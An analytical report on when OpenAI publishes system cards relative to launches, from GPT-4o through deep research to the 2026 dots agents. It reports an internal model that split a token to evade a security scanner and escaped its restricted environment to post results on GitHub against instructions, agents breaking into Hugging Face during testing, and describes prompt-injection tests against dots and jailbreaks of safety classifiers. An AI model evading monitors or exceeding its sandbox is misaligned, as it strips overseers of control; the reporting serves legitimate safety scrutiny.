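| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | Pro, Plus and Team subscribers | Following weeks, Enterprise and Edu | 17 July 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | ChatGPT users, including free users, and developers | A week later, Enterprise and Edu | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
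| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | ChatGPT and API customers | Same day | 5 March 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | Paying customers | Same day | None of its own | No separate card |
| GPT-5.6 | Preview before 9 July 2026 | Selected partners | 9 July 2026 | One card for the preview, a later one for the full release | None at the wider release |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | A limited set of organisations | Following days, paid ChatGPT plans and API | 3 September 2026 | 0 |
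| Dots | 29 September 2026 | Pro subscribers, among personal accounts | 2 December 2026, Plus | 29 September 2026, appendix | 0 |

Counting partner trials could lengthen the two earliest lags. On the day GPT-4 launched, Microsoft confirmed that its Bing chatbot had been running on an early version of the model for five weeks, so members of the public had used GPT-4 before OpenAI published anything about its safety. Be My Eyes, an app for blind and partially sighted people, had been testing GPT-4's image features with some of its users since March 2023, six months before the card on image input. The table excludes both trials because Bing was Microsoft's product and the Be My Eyes users had joined a test.

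OpenAI published two cards late in almost four years, both within a nine-month period in 2024 and 2025, so late publication is not a regular practice. Releases without their own card are more common. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model, and has relied on existing cards for new versions of products, such as the free and API versions of deep research.

### GPT-4o in 2024

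When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it released only text and image input and text output. It said the model's audio abilities brought new risks that needed more work, and promised details in a "forthcoming system card". It also said GPT-4o did not score above Medium in any of the four categories of the Preparedness Framework. On 18 July it released a smaller version, GPT-4o mini, and again referred readers to the forthcoming card.

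"Not above Medium" could describe sixteen different sets of ratings, because each of the four categories could be Low or Medium. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, complained repeatedly that OpenAI had not given a rating for each category. The framework at the time provided for a public scorecard with these ratings, before and after mitigation.

OpenAI added a short passage headed "Risk Scorecard" to GPT-4o's launch page between 24 and 26 July 2024, according to archived copies of the page. It gave the model a single overall rating, Medium both before and after mitigation. The passage was dated 8 May, five days before the launch. If OpenAI set the rating on that date, it could have published the scorecard at launch.

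Stein-Perlman objected that this was still not the scorecard OpenAI had promised. He wrote in early August that he would probably have had no complaint if the company had admitted it was behind schedule and explained its plan. OpenAI published the card five days later. He welcomed it and said it contained most of what he had wanted, though he found too little detail about the tests for severe risks.

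OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and model autonomy, and only just Medium for persuasion. Given ten attempts at each hacking challenge, the model solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. It never completed a full test of copying itself and acquiring resources in 100 trials. The persuasion rating came from the model's written text, which was more persuasive than professional human writing in three of twelve comparisons but not overall.

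Most of these results concerned abilities that customers had been using since May. OpenAI ran its severe-risk tests on the model's text capabilities and included audio only in the persuasion tests. It reports that it tested throughout development and ran a final round before launch. Work on voice therefore does not explain why OpenAI waited until August to publish the cybersecurity, biology and autonomy ratings. OpenAI could have published a card on text and images in May and an addendum on voice in the summer, as it has since done for other products.

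The voice results did need more time. To measure how persuasive the model's voice was, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without close Senate races, then surveyed them again a week later. AI audio clips had 78% of the effect of human ones, and conversations with the model had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. Testers also found that the model occasionally imitated the user's voice. In one recording, it shouted "No!" and then continued in a voice like the tester's. OpenAI added a filter that compares the output with the approved voices and stops the conversation if they differ.

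The card was nearly on time for voice users. The first small group got the new voice mode on 30 July, nine days before the card was published, and most Plus subscribers got it more than six weeks after publication. People who used GPT-4o for text and images, a far larger group than deep research's first subscribers, had the model for 87 days before the card appeared. Some of its contents would have been useful to them. For example, OpenAI ran 22 tests of the model's medical knowledge, based on 11 sets of text questions, and warned that the scores did not measure how useful the model would be in real clinical work.

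The card also includes outside assessments that OpenAI arranged only after the text launch. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, tested an agent built on GPT-4o on 77 tasks in areas such as software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and compared it with people working under different time limits. GPT-4o did better than GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's previous leading model. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, used 14 tasks to test for abilities a model would need to scheme against its developer. GPT-4o was good at answering questions about what other people believe but weak at applying that reasoning while carrying out a task. Apollo thought the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

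These assessments could not have influenced the decision to release GPT-4o in May. Stein-Perlman called them better than nothing but much less valuable than tests before deployment. A card published on 13 May could not have included them, so readers got a fuller document by waiting. That is a stronger reason to update a card after launch than to withhold the first version, because OpenAI had its own severe-risk results well before the outside ones.

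### Operator and GPT-4.5 in early 2025

OpenAI released Operator, its web-browsing agent, on 23 January, ten days before deep research, and published its *Operator System Card* (2025) the same day. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes the first version as a "research preview" for Pro subscribers in the United States. The system card rates Operator Medium for persuasion and Low in the other three categories, and discusses three risks specific to the product: harmful tasks, mistakes by the model and prompt injection.

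Operator was similar to deep research: both were agents that browsed the web, launched first to Pro subscribers, and had an overall rating of Medium. OpenAI also justified the two limited launches in the same way. When it announced the model behind Operator, it linked the Pro preview to its strategy of iterative deployment and said that feedback from real use would help it refine safety measures. It also referred readers to a finished system card, which it could not do when it announced deep research.

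OpenAI published the GPT-4.5 system card on the day it launched the model, 27 February, two days after the deep research card. It again called the release a research preview, gave it to Pro subscribers first and opened it to Plus and Team subscribers the following week. GPT-4.5 is a slightly weaker comparison than Operator, because developers, not just Pro subscribers, could use it from the start through the API.

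OpenAI launched Codex, its coding agent, on 16 May 2025 and published an addendum to the o3 and o4-mini system card the same day. The launch was for Pro, Team and Enterprise customers, and Plus subscribers got access more than two weeks later.

OpenAI published system cards for Operator in January and GPT-4.5 in February before either was released to Plus users, so a Pro-only start cannot by itself explain the delay for deep research.

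The underlying models offer another possible explanation. OpenAI built Operator on GPT-4o, whose card had been public for five months, while deep research ran on an early version of o3, which had no card. Documenting a new model takes more work than documenting a new product built on a known one. But GPT-4.5 was also a new model without an earlier card, and OpenAI documented it on the first day. Neither the subscription tier nor the new model alone explains the 23-day delay. Deep research was both a browsing agent and the first public use of o3, and that combination might explain the delay, but two comparisons aren't enough to tell.

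### GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026

On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro. The Pro version was for customers who wanted the best possible performance on complex tasks and would accept a higher price and a longer wait. OpenAI published a system card the same day, but only for the Thinking version, as the title of the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) indicates. OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. It was the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability.

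So the customers who paid most had the stronger version, which had no safety results of its own. Two outside researchers who criticised the release had found the same problem with an earlier model. They had run GPT-5.2 Pro on a biology benchmark by mistake, which cost $6,000, and it did much better than they expected. They could not compare this with OpenAI's safety results because there were none for the Pro version. They still considered it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, mainly because OpenAI's existing filters also applied to it.

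OpenAI's answer is that a Pro version is not a separate model. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model with a setting that uses "parallel test time compute", which means the system spends more computing power on a question by working along several lines at once. OpenAI generally treats the ordinary version's results as "strong proxies" for Pro's. It used the same reasoning in the GPT-5 card in August 2025, and for o3-pro, two months before that, it referred readers to the o3 card. After learning of these earlier statements, the two researchers corrected their account but continued to call for separate tests.

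How good the proxy is depends on the test. A test that gives the ordinary version only one attempt can considerably understate what the Pro version can do. Suppose a model solves a task in one attempt out of five. Eight independent attempts would produce at least one correct answer about 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸), so a system that ran all eight and always recognised a correct answer would score about 83%, compared with 20% for the ordinary version. Real systems are less reliable at picking the correct answer, so the gain would be smaller.

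OpenAI's position is stronger for tests that already allow many attempts, such as the hacking challenges in the deep research card. An attacker can also imitate a Pro version by asking the ordinary one the same question repeatedly and keeping the best answer. If the ordinary version is safe against this, the Pro setting should add little danger.

The proxy is least reliable when a model is close to a risk threshold, because a small gain could then change its rating. OpenAI accepted this in the GPT-5 card and ran separate biology tests on the Pro version because the model was near the High level. The ordinary version of GPT-5.4 was already High in biology and cybersecurity, so separate results for Pro would have helped readers judge whether it approached Critical in those areas.

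Miles Brundage objected when OpenAI released o3-pro without its own card. He argued that the term "system card" implies that the model is not the only thing that matters, and that if OpenAI had decided a full assessment was not worth the time, it should say so. His argument fits OpenAI's GPT-4 card, which defined the system as including the safeguards and controls around the model. The amount of computing power a customer can apply to a question is also part of the system.

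OpenAI was more explicit with GPT-5.5, seven weeks after GPT-5.4. In the April card, it disclosed its assumption about GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI says in the introduction that it tested Pro separately "in certain cases", where it judged that the extra computing power could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. A day after publication, it added information on the safeguards for both versions in the API.

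GPT-5.4 Pro is not an example of a late system card, because either the Thinking card covers it and it was documented on launch day, or it still has no card.

### Dots and other staged releases in 2026

OpenAI continued to release products in stages in 2026. It published a preview card for GPT-5.6 while only selected partners had the models, and a fuller card for the general release. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches an AI agent built to automate your entire job* (2026) dates that release to 9 July. On the same day, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer office tasks. Pro, Enterprise and Edu customers received it before Plus and Business customers, according to OpenAI's release notes. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations and published a card the same day.

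Dots are the closest recent parallel to deep research. Each of these always-on agents has its own cloud computer and browser, and can handle email, make purchases and follow up on recurring tasks. OpenAI announced dots in *Introducing dots* on 29 September 2026. People with personal accounts needed a Pro subscription, which by then started at $100 a month. On 2 December, 64 days later, OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers worldwide and extended them to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, according to *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

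Sam Altman said OpenAI started with Pro because dots needed a lot of computing power and a limited rollout would help the company and its users learn how people used them, as Ortiz reported in *Dots opens up* (2026). OpenAI later told reporters that its Pro users were "eager early adopters" who had helped make dots more reliable, according to Forlini in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). The company also credited more efficient models for the Plus release. It had tried dots with selected Plus subscribers in November, as Keverenge noted in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026).

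This time OpenAI published its tests on launch day instead of waiting until the cheaper tier got access. It added an appendix on dots to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The same day, OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explained the product's controls for a general audience. Pro subscribers could read the results on the day they got access, and Plus subscribers could read them two months before they got access.

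The appendix covers the risks of this product as well as those of the underlying model. One danger is that an agent reading email all day will eventually obey a malicious message. In each of 100 test runs, OpenAI sent a dot 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks designed to make it reveal private information, forward mail or divert payments. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In a second test, an automated attacker kept rewriting a single email in response to the dot's behaviour, and failed in all 2,638 valid attempts.

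Human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation rules and retested selected scenarios. It acknowledged that some vulnerabilities remained, but considered the release acceptable because the attacks usually needed extensive preparation and either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques. Customers could learn from this on the first day that giving a dot unlimited permission was unwise.

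Dots did less well when they had to keep several jobs apart. OpenAI gave them an initial task, five or ten related tasks, and then a final one, and changed their permissions along the way, sometimes without telling them. It found moderate breaches, such as carrying information from one job to another or making an edit outside the task, in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and 19.7% of runs with ten. It found no severe breaches. The result matters for a product that people leave running for weeks, and testing the model on single tasks would not have shown it.

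The main limitation of the early appendix is that the product has since changed. In September, OpenAI wrote that dots would run on GPT-6 Astra, and it tested the smaller GPT-6 Sol in the same setup only for comparison. Forlini reported that OpenAI began sending some tasks in November to models that use less computing power, starting with GPT-6.1 Terra. *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's collection of cards and updates, lists an addendum on that model. But a Plus subscriber who read the September appendix on 2 December would have seen test results for GPT-6 Astra, even though a different model might have been answering their email.

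## Why did OpenAI tie the card to the wider release?

OpenAI treated the February 2025 launch of deep research to Pro subscribers as a limited release, and apparently believed it owed the public a system card only once it opened the tool to more people. It has not published a full explanation. The company makes a good case for releasing products in stages in its general writing on safety, but it does not explain why the test results should wait for a later stage.

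### Which customers counted

Zvi Mowshowitz gives the most detailed account in *We're in Deep Research*. OpenAI had sent him its formal statement promising a card when Plus users got access. As he understood it, the company carried out its Preparedness testing before any release, including a limited one, but considered itself obliged to share safety information only when a new model reached Plus users, free users or developers using the API, not when it went to Pro subscribers alone. He writes that he had confirmation that the card would come before the wider release, and that OpenAI would interpret its obligations this way in future.

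Mowshowitz is the only source for this rule. OpenAI's public note fits his account, but it did not mention free users or the API, or set out a general policy. He does not quote anyone at OpenAI, so the wording of the rule may be his own.

OpenAI's releases only partly match the rule. GPT-4o went to free users and developers in May 2024 without a card, although OpenAI may have adopted the rule after that. Operator launched only to Pro subscribers, so the rule did not require a card, but OpenAI published one the same day. If Mowshowitz is right, the rule was a minimum that OpenAI sometimes exceeded.

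OpenAI first mentioned a card a day after the launch, so it may have planned the card's date all along or chosen it in response to complaints. Mowshowitz had the impression that OpenAI rushed the launch to draw attention away from R1, a reasoning model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January. He stressed that this was "completely unstated and not at all confirmed".

### Iterative deployment

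OpenAI's justification at launch was iterative deployment, an idea it had been developing for years. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which it published in February 2023, argued that a gradual transition to very powerful AI would be safer than a sudden one, because people and institutions could get to know each system, and regulate it, while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI would also learn from running each system and apply the lessons to the next.

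The alternative to gradual release would be to keep AI in the laboratory until it was extremely capable, which would leave little room for error when it was released. OpenAI called this a "one shot to get it right" scenario. The blogger Scott Alexander restates the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, saying that society can prepare better for problems such as unemployment and misinformation when it has actual AI systems to think about.

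Two months later, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) applied the principle to the company's products. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because it could not predict every way people would use or abuse a system. It therefore released new systems to "a steadily broadening group of people" and improved them along the way. Customers used the models through OpenAI's own services or its API, so the company could monitor how they were used and act against misuse. OpenAI still promised to test each system rigorously and consult outside experts before release, and said it had spent more than six months on the safety of GPT-4 before launching it.

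OpenAI went further in March 2025, shortly after it published the deep research card. *How we think about safety and alignment* explained that the company had once expected a single leap from harmless to world-changing AI. On that view, developers should practice for the leap by treating present systems with far more caution than their abilities seem to require. OpenAI now expected a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, so it saw experience with the current system as the best preparation for the next. It concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

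OpenAI cited GPT-2, a 2019 language model that it had at first released only in a smaller version, as an example of the earlier thinking. Miles Brundage disputed this, arguing that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reported his wider concern that the company was leaning towards releasing models unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger.

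So Brundage accepted the principle but disagreed about how much caution it requires. He had taken the same position when deep research launched, writing that he saw the value of iterative deployment but that it did not mean "anything goes as long as it's 200/month".

The best evidence for OpenAI's premise came more than a year later, from an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. Staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had missed, such as the model splitting up a password-like token so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations,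 the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and it judged the cases they missed to be low in severity.

In this example, early use revealed faults that tests had missed. But the users were employees, so it supports starting with a small, closely watched group and does not show that the group has to include paying customers.

### From a staged release to a later card

OpenAI never set out a complete argument for publishing the deep research card at the wider release. One can be put together from its statements, with some gaps filled in:

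| Step in the argument | Did OpenAI state it? |
|---|---|
| The model passed its safety tests and reviews before any customer could use it. | Yes, in the February note and the card |
| Tests cannot reveal everything that people will do with a product. | Yes, in 2023, about its systems in general |
| The first customers should therefore be few, with a cap on their use. | In part. It favoured starting with small groups, but explained the limits on deep research by the cost of computing |
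| OpenAI runs the tool on its own servers, so it can watch for misuse and withdraw access. | In part. It promised close monitoring, but did not say when it would withdraw the tool |
| Early use and further tests lead to improvements before most customers arrive. | Yes as a principle. For deep research it reported further tests, but not what they changed |
| A card published at that point describes the product that most people will get. | No, this step is a reconstruction |

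The last step is partly convincing because OpenAI expected to keep testing for about a month, and a card from 2 February would have lacked the second round of tests. If OpenAI had changed the safeguards in the meantime, Plus subscribers might have relied on outdated figures. Pro subscribers had chosen an expensive tier that often got tools early, and OpenAI had told them that testing would continue. OpenAI may have thought it more useful to publish a finished card for the larger group of Plus subscribers than a provisional one for Pro subscribers.

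But the first five steps justify only the staged release. They would apply equally if OpenAI had published its existing results on 2 February and added the later ones on 25 February. According to the first step, OpenAI already had enough results to rate the model. Writing them up for the public takes time, so the delay does not show that the early tests were incomplete. It still needs a separate reason, though, and OpenAI did not give one.

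Iterative deployment is even a reason to publish early. In the March 2025 text, OpenAI gives it three purposes: to better understand safety and misuse, to give society time to adapt, and to bring people the benefits of AI. OpenAI can learn from its customers, and they can benefit, without a card, but society has a harder time adapting to a system when only the developer knows its test results. For 23 days the public could see what deep research did well but could not read OpenAI's warning that its models were close to helping novices create biological threats.

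The argument also depends on what OpenAI would have done if the later tests had gone badly. Brundage asked at the launch whether the company would stop the deployment if the model scored High. OpenAI had said only that the Plus release depended on the safety checks. It probably would have withdrawn the tool from Pro subscribers too, since its policy at the time did not allow it to release a model that scored High, but it made no specific promise to do so.

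### Was the Pro launch a limited release?

OpenAI's case is stronger if the Pro launch was truly limited, but Mowshowitz doubted that it was. He noted that anyone could pay $200, perhaps using a VPN to disguise which country they were in, and that a person who wanted more than 100 queries a month could open several accounts. He concluded that this was "not that limited a release in terms of the biggest worries".

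The price and the cap did reduce total use. OpenAI did not say how many subscribers each plan had, but suppose there were 50 Plus subscribers for every Pro subscriber. Opening the tool to Plus would then give 51 times as many people access. The maximum number of queries would rise only about sixfold, because each Plus subscriber got just 10 a month. For every Pro subscriber, the monthly maximum would go from 100 to 620 (120 for that subscriber under the new limit and 500 for the 50 Plus subscribers).

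Calling the Pro launch limited was reasonable for harms that can happen to any customer, such as an invented fact in a medical report or a malicious web page that alters an answer. If each query carries the same small risk, a sixth of the queries means about a sixth of the cases. OpenAI also has fewer conversations to monitor and can correct a common fault before it affects more people.

Deliberate misuse is different, because one capable person may be enough to cause serious harm. Suppose one customer in a million would use the tool for a serious attack. If such people are spread evenly, a group of 100,000 customers has about a 10% chance of including at least one, while a group of five million almost certainly does. Keeping the group small would then help a great deal if the price deters attackers as often as it deters everyone else. But someone planning a profitable fraud has more reason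 to pay $200 than someone who wants help choosing a fridge. If all five attackers among the five million are willing to pay, a launch at that price keeps none of them out.

The wider release did not make large-scale use cheaper. As Willison noted on 25 February, Plus subscribers paid $20 a month for 10 queries, or $2 per query. Pro subscribers had paid the same rate since the launch, at $200 a month for 100 queries. An attacker who needed only a few queries could now get them for $20 instead of $200. One who needed 100 would have paid $200 either way, for one Pro account before the wider release or ten Plus accounts after it.

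The move from Pro to Plus on 25 February mattered much more for everyday risks, which many more people could now encounter, than for determined misuse. OpenAI's severe-risk ratings mainly concern determined misuse, so the move was a weak reason to start publishing those results.

To keep out a determined misuser, a company has to limit access by who the customer is, so that it can refuse people with no good reason to have it. OpenAI recognised this in *How we think about safety and alignment*, writing that it might restrict especially risky models to "trusted users" or to constrained environments. It has since begun some releases this way, giving GPT-5.6 first to selected partners and GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations. OpenAI limited access to ChatGPT Pro by price and did not select the customers.

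Because OpenAI ran the tool on its own servers, it could watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, which a developer cannot do once people have downloaded its model. But monitoring works only if the company recognises the misuse, and closing an account does not take back a report the user already has.

Restricting a system to a small number of users does little to limit its effects if it can act on the internet. OpenAI's 2026 account of its long-running model includes an example. The company had told the model to post the results of an experiment only to Slack, its internal messaging service, but the model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The leak was harmless and OpenAI quickly closed the contribution, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The same concern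 applied only weakly to deep research, which could do less because it read web pages and wrote reports.

Mowshowitz conceded that the tool's slow speed and limited capacity might make it mostly harmless, and he had some sympathy for the pressure OpenAI was under. He considered the difference between the ChatGPT interface and the API more important than the difference between Pro and Plus. API customers can automate their requests, which is a good reason to expect a card before API access. His main worry was precedent. If OpenAI released a model without a card under the pressure of early 2025, he expected it to do worse when the stakes and the pressure were higher.

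### David Robinson's objection

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, later rejected the reasoning behind iterative deployment. He resigned in autumn 2026 and explained why in an *Atlantic* essay published on 3 October, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026), Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches. He was therefore at OpenAI when it released GPT-4o and deep research.

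Robinson described iterative deployment as trial and error, in which OpenAI looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable". Some failures are unavoidable because the company learns of some faults only when they cause trouble. This is tolerable while each failure is small enough to repair, but more capable systems can do more damage before anyone intervenes.

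Robinson wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with careful planning and several layers of protection, so that one human mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI had made a similar comparison in March 2025, when it wrote that it drew on the layered defences used in aerospace and nuclear power. Robinson wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft or reactors safe.

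His main example was the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported that he cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. Because the incident happened during testing, it is strong evidence about the company's general level of care but weaker evidence about releasing products to customers in stages. It also shows that delaying a release does not remove the danger if the developer's own tests are not secure.

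OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. He said that it paused training or held models back when necessary, and that it was strengthening the security of its testing environments, expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) provided some recent evidence for this, reporting that OpenAI had cancelled its latest model over safety problems found in testing and had stopped training its most advanced models.

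The reply is more about how serious the failures would be than whether they can be avoided. Holding back a dangerous model can prevent the worst outcomes, but OpenAI itself says that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour. Both sides therefore agree that some faults will appear only in use, but they disagree about whether OpenAI can keep the consequences small. It probably could for deep research in February 2025, since the model was rated Medium and worked slowly under a monthly cap. That is harder to assume for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity.

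Robinson's objection applies only indirectly to late cards, because an early card would not have prevented the failures he described. But if OpenAI relies partly on early customers to find faults, those customers have good reason to want to know which faults it has already found. Robinson did not expect the company to change by itself. He wrote that he and his colleagues had been too busy with launches to consider major changes, and that much of the solution was stronger outside incentives for safety.

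## Why do critics want the card before anyone outside has access?

Critics mainly argue that customers face a product's risks from the first day they can use it, but only the developer knows how it judged those risks until the card appears. Miles Brundage and Zvi Mowshowitz made this argument to OpenAI within days of deep research's launch, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, raised related concerns two months later. Other researchers think launch day is too late, because a model can do harm while only the company's own staff are using it.

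### The first objections

In posts that Mowshowitz quotes in *We're in Deep Research*, Brundage was sad to find that deep research had no system card "or even any brief discussion of red teaming". He was concerned because the tool had doubled the score on Humanity's Last Exam, and he thought o3-mini, a smaller model, was already getting into dangerous territory in some areas. He was still excited to try deep research and accepted the value of iterative deployment.

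A paragraph on red teaming would have addressed part of this complaint. In its note of 3 February, OpenAI gave an overall rating but did not answer his questions about whether people had tried to make the model misbehave and whether a High score would stop the rollout.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *OpenAI releases deep research agent* asked whether there had been "no preparedness evaluations" at all. OpenAI says it had completed them before the launch, but without a card the commenter could not tell whether the tests were unpublished or had never been run.

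Brundage's defence of the staged GPT-2 release explains why he could support iterative deployment and still object. According to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety Narrative*, he stressed that OpenAI had shared what it learned at each stage. On this view, publishing the lessons is part of a staged release. OpenAI also released deep research in stages, but it published almost nothing about safety at the first one.

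### Checking the reasoning before people are exposed

When a system card comes out on launch day, readers can question specific safety findings right away. The o3-mini system card reports that ten nuclear and radiological experts held 123 conversations with a version of the model that had no safety training (OpenAI, 2025). The experts first rated eight of the conversations High risk, but later reviewers downgraded all eight. Readers could ask why the reviewers disagreed with the experts on the day o3-mini launched. Deep research subscribers had to wait 23 days for a card that let them ask such specific questions.

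The best reply to these critics is that outsiders can ask questions but can rarely stop a launch. Brundage and Mowshowitz could not delay the launch of deep research when it had no card, so they would have been unlikely to delay it by finding a weak passage in one.

Some of the clearest cases of outsiders improving a company's safeguards also came from access to its systems rather than from reading its documents. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers unreleased versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The testers found ways past the filters, including coded messages and jailbreaks that worked on many kinds of request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them. In its account of external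 testing, OpenAI says it regularly summarises such pre-deployment assessments in its system cards. Outside testing can therefore happen before launch even if the card comes later.

Customers can benefit from a card even if they can't stop a launch. A law firm that reads about prompt injection can keep client files out of the tool, and a doctor who reads the hallucination results can check more of a report the tool writes. Most customers have no red team, so the card is their main source of information about these risks.

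This works less well for severe risks. A worrying test result will not deter someone planning an attack, and the victims need not be customers. An early card protects those victims only if a reader has the power to act on it. Anthropic has proposed a larger role for government, in a plan the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes as a testing regime in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. Without such an authority, the case for checking before exposure is much stronger for a product's everyday risks than for catastrophic ones.

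### Showing which tests came first

A card published on launch day can include only tests the developer had finished by then. The card for deep research came out after launch and does not date its results, so readers cannot tell from it what OpenAI knew when it gave the first customers access.

A card published after launch also benefits from hindsight. By 25 February OpenAI had watched people use deep research for three weeks, with no publicly known case of serious harm. A company can more easily write that a release poses little risk after such a period than before it. With a launch-day card, the company commits to a judgement before it knows the outcome, and readers can later compare that judgement with what happened.

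OpenAI has published this kind of detail on time. In the o3-mini card, it reported running the red teaming and two persuasion tests on a nearly final version of the model, and all the other tests on the version it launched. It considered the earlier results still valid because the two versions differed only by small improvements. Readers who disagree know which results to question.

A system card published on launch day can still describe the wrong model. Mowshowitz's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* concluded that the data in OpenAI's card for o1 did not reflect the model the company had released. A launch-day card proves that the tests came before the launch, but not that OpenAI tested the product customers received.

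Internal records could establish the order of the tests just as well, because test logs carry dates. An auditor who inspected the logs could also find tests that the company had left out of its card. Brundage himself now works on this approach. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), with contributors from more than twenty organisations, argues for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies.

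For now, auditing supplements early publication more than it replaces it. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed OpenAI's 2026 proposal for governing advanced AI and found that much of what the proposed system would depend on did not yet exist, including the institutions that would carry out assessments. But Charnock and colleagues report that METR carried out a risk assessment in 2026 using the strongest internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. No comparable assessment covered deep research in February 2025.

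OpenAI could also have put a date beside each result in the late card, which would have required neither an auditor nor an earlier deadline. Readers would still have had to trust the dates, but they could have separated the tests that supported the launch from those run afterward.

### Stopping exceptions from spreading

Mowshowitz worried less about deep research itself than about how OpenAI would behave later, "with higher stakes, under much more pressure". A fixed rule is most useful in those conditions because staff don't have to argue for a delay each time a competitor releases something.

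Since then, OpenAI has done better on late cards than he expected. It has not published another card late for a major release, and it documented GPT-6 Astra, a far more dangerous model than deep research, on the first day. Its exceptions have concerned which products need a card, as with GPT-4.1 and o3-pro.

Brundage saw the o3-pro decision as part of the same problem and warned that "lax processes/corner-cutting/groupthink get more dangerous each day". Mowshowitz had a more practical objection and wanted to see o3-pro's new test scores beside the old ones, because extra computing power had presumably changed the results.

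The Pro exception lasted long enough to surprise people who follow these documents closely. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), Parv Mahajan and a co-author say they had wrongly assumed that the three leading American developers would publish something like a model card with every model that advanced the state of the art. They were embarrassed to have taken so long to notice.

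A rule that the card must appear by first access would not have prevented this, because OpenAI could reply that the existing card already covered the Pro version. To stop such exceptions, the rule would also have to define how large a product change must be to require new tests.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, and CyberScoop quoted Adler's response to a change in how the company tested fine-tuned models (models given further training for a particular purpose). He accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests were necessary, and thought it better to drop a commitment than to keep it and not follow it. But he wanted OpenAI to be "clearer about having backed off". By that standard, OpenAI could have released deep research without a card if it had openly explained the exception on the first day, instead of after people complained.

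The main objection to a firm deadline is that it may produce less thorough cards, since staff who cannot move the date can only cut the contents. A company that follows a strict rule may also lose time to rivals that do not. Adler's answer to competition was to apply the same minimum to every developer, which would remove the advantage of rushing. In his newsletter that month, he called for a "minimum testing period" for frontier AI, in a piece subtitled "Safety shouldn't put you behind". Two weeks later, he argued that minimum safety practices were needed because a voluntary "race to the top" was not reliable enough.

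### Information that other safety work needs

OpenAI published the o3-mini card on 31 January 2025 and launched deep research two days later. Mowshowitz inferred that OpenAI had not used deep research when it evaluated o3-mini. He thought it should have, and that it should include the tool in every later test under the Preparedness Framework.

He argues that a person who wants to misuse a model can use other tools at the same time. In one o3-mini test, seven biology experts spent a week using the model to answer questions about biological threats. All seven found that it gave them significant help beyond what they could get from the internet. Two days after the card appeared, anyone with a Pro subscription could ask deep research to read the literature and then give its report to o3-mini. The test did not cover that combination, so it may have understated what the two products could do together.

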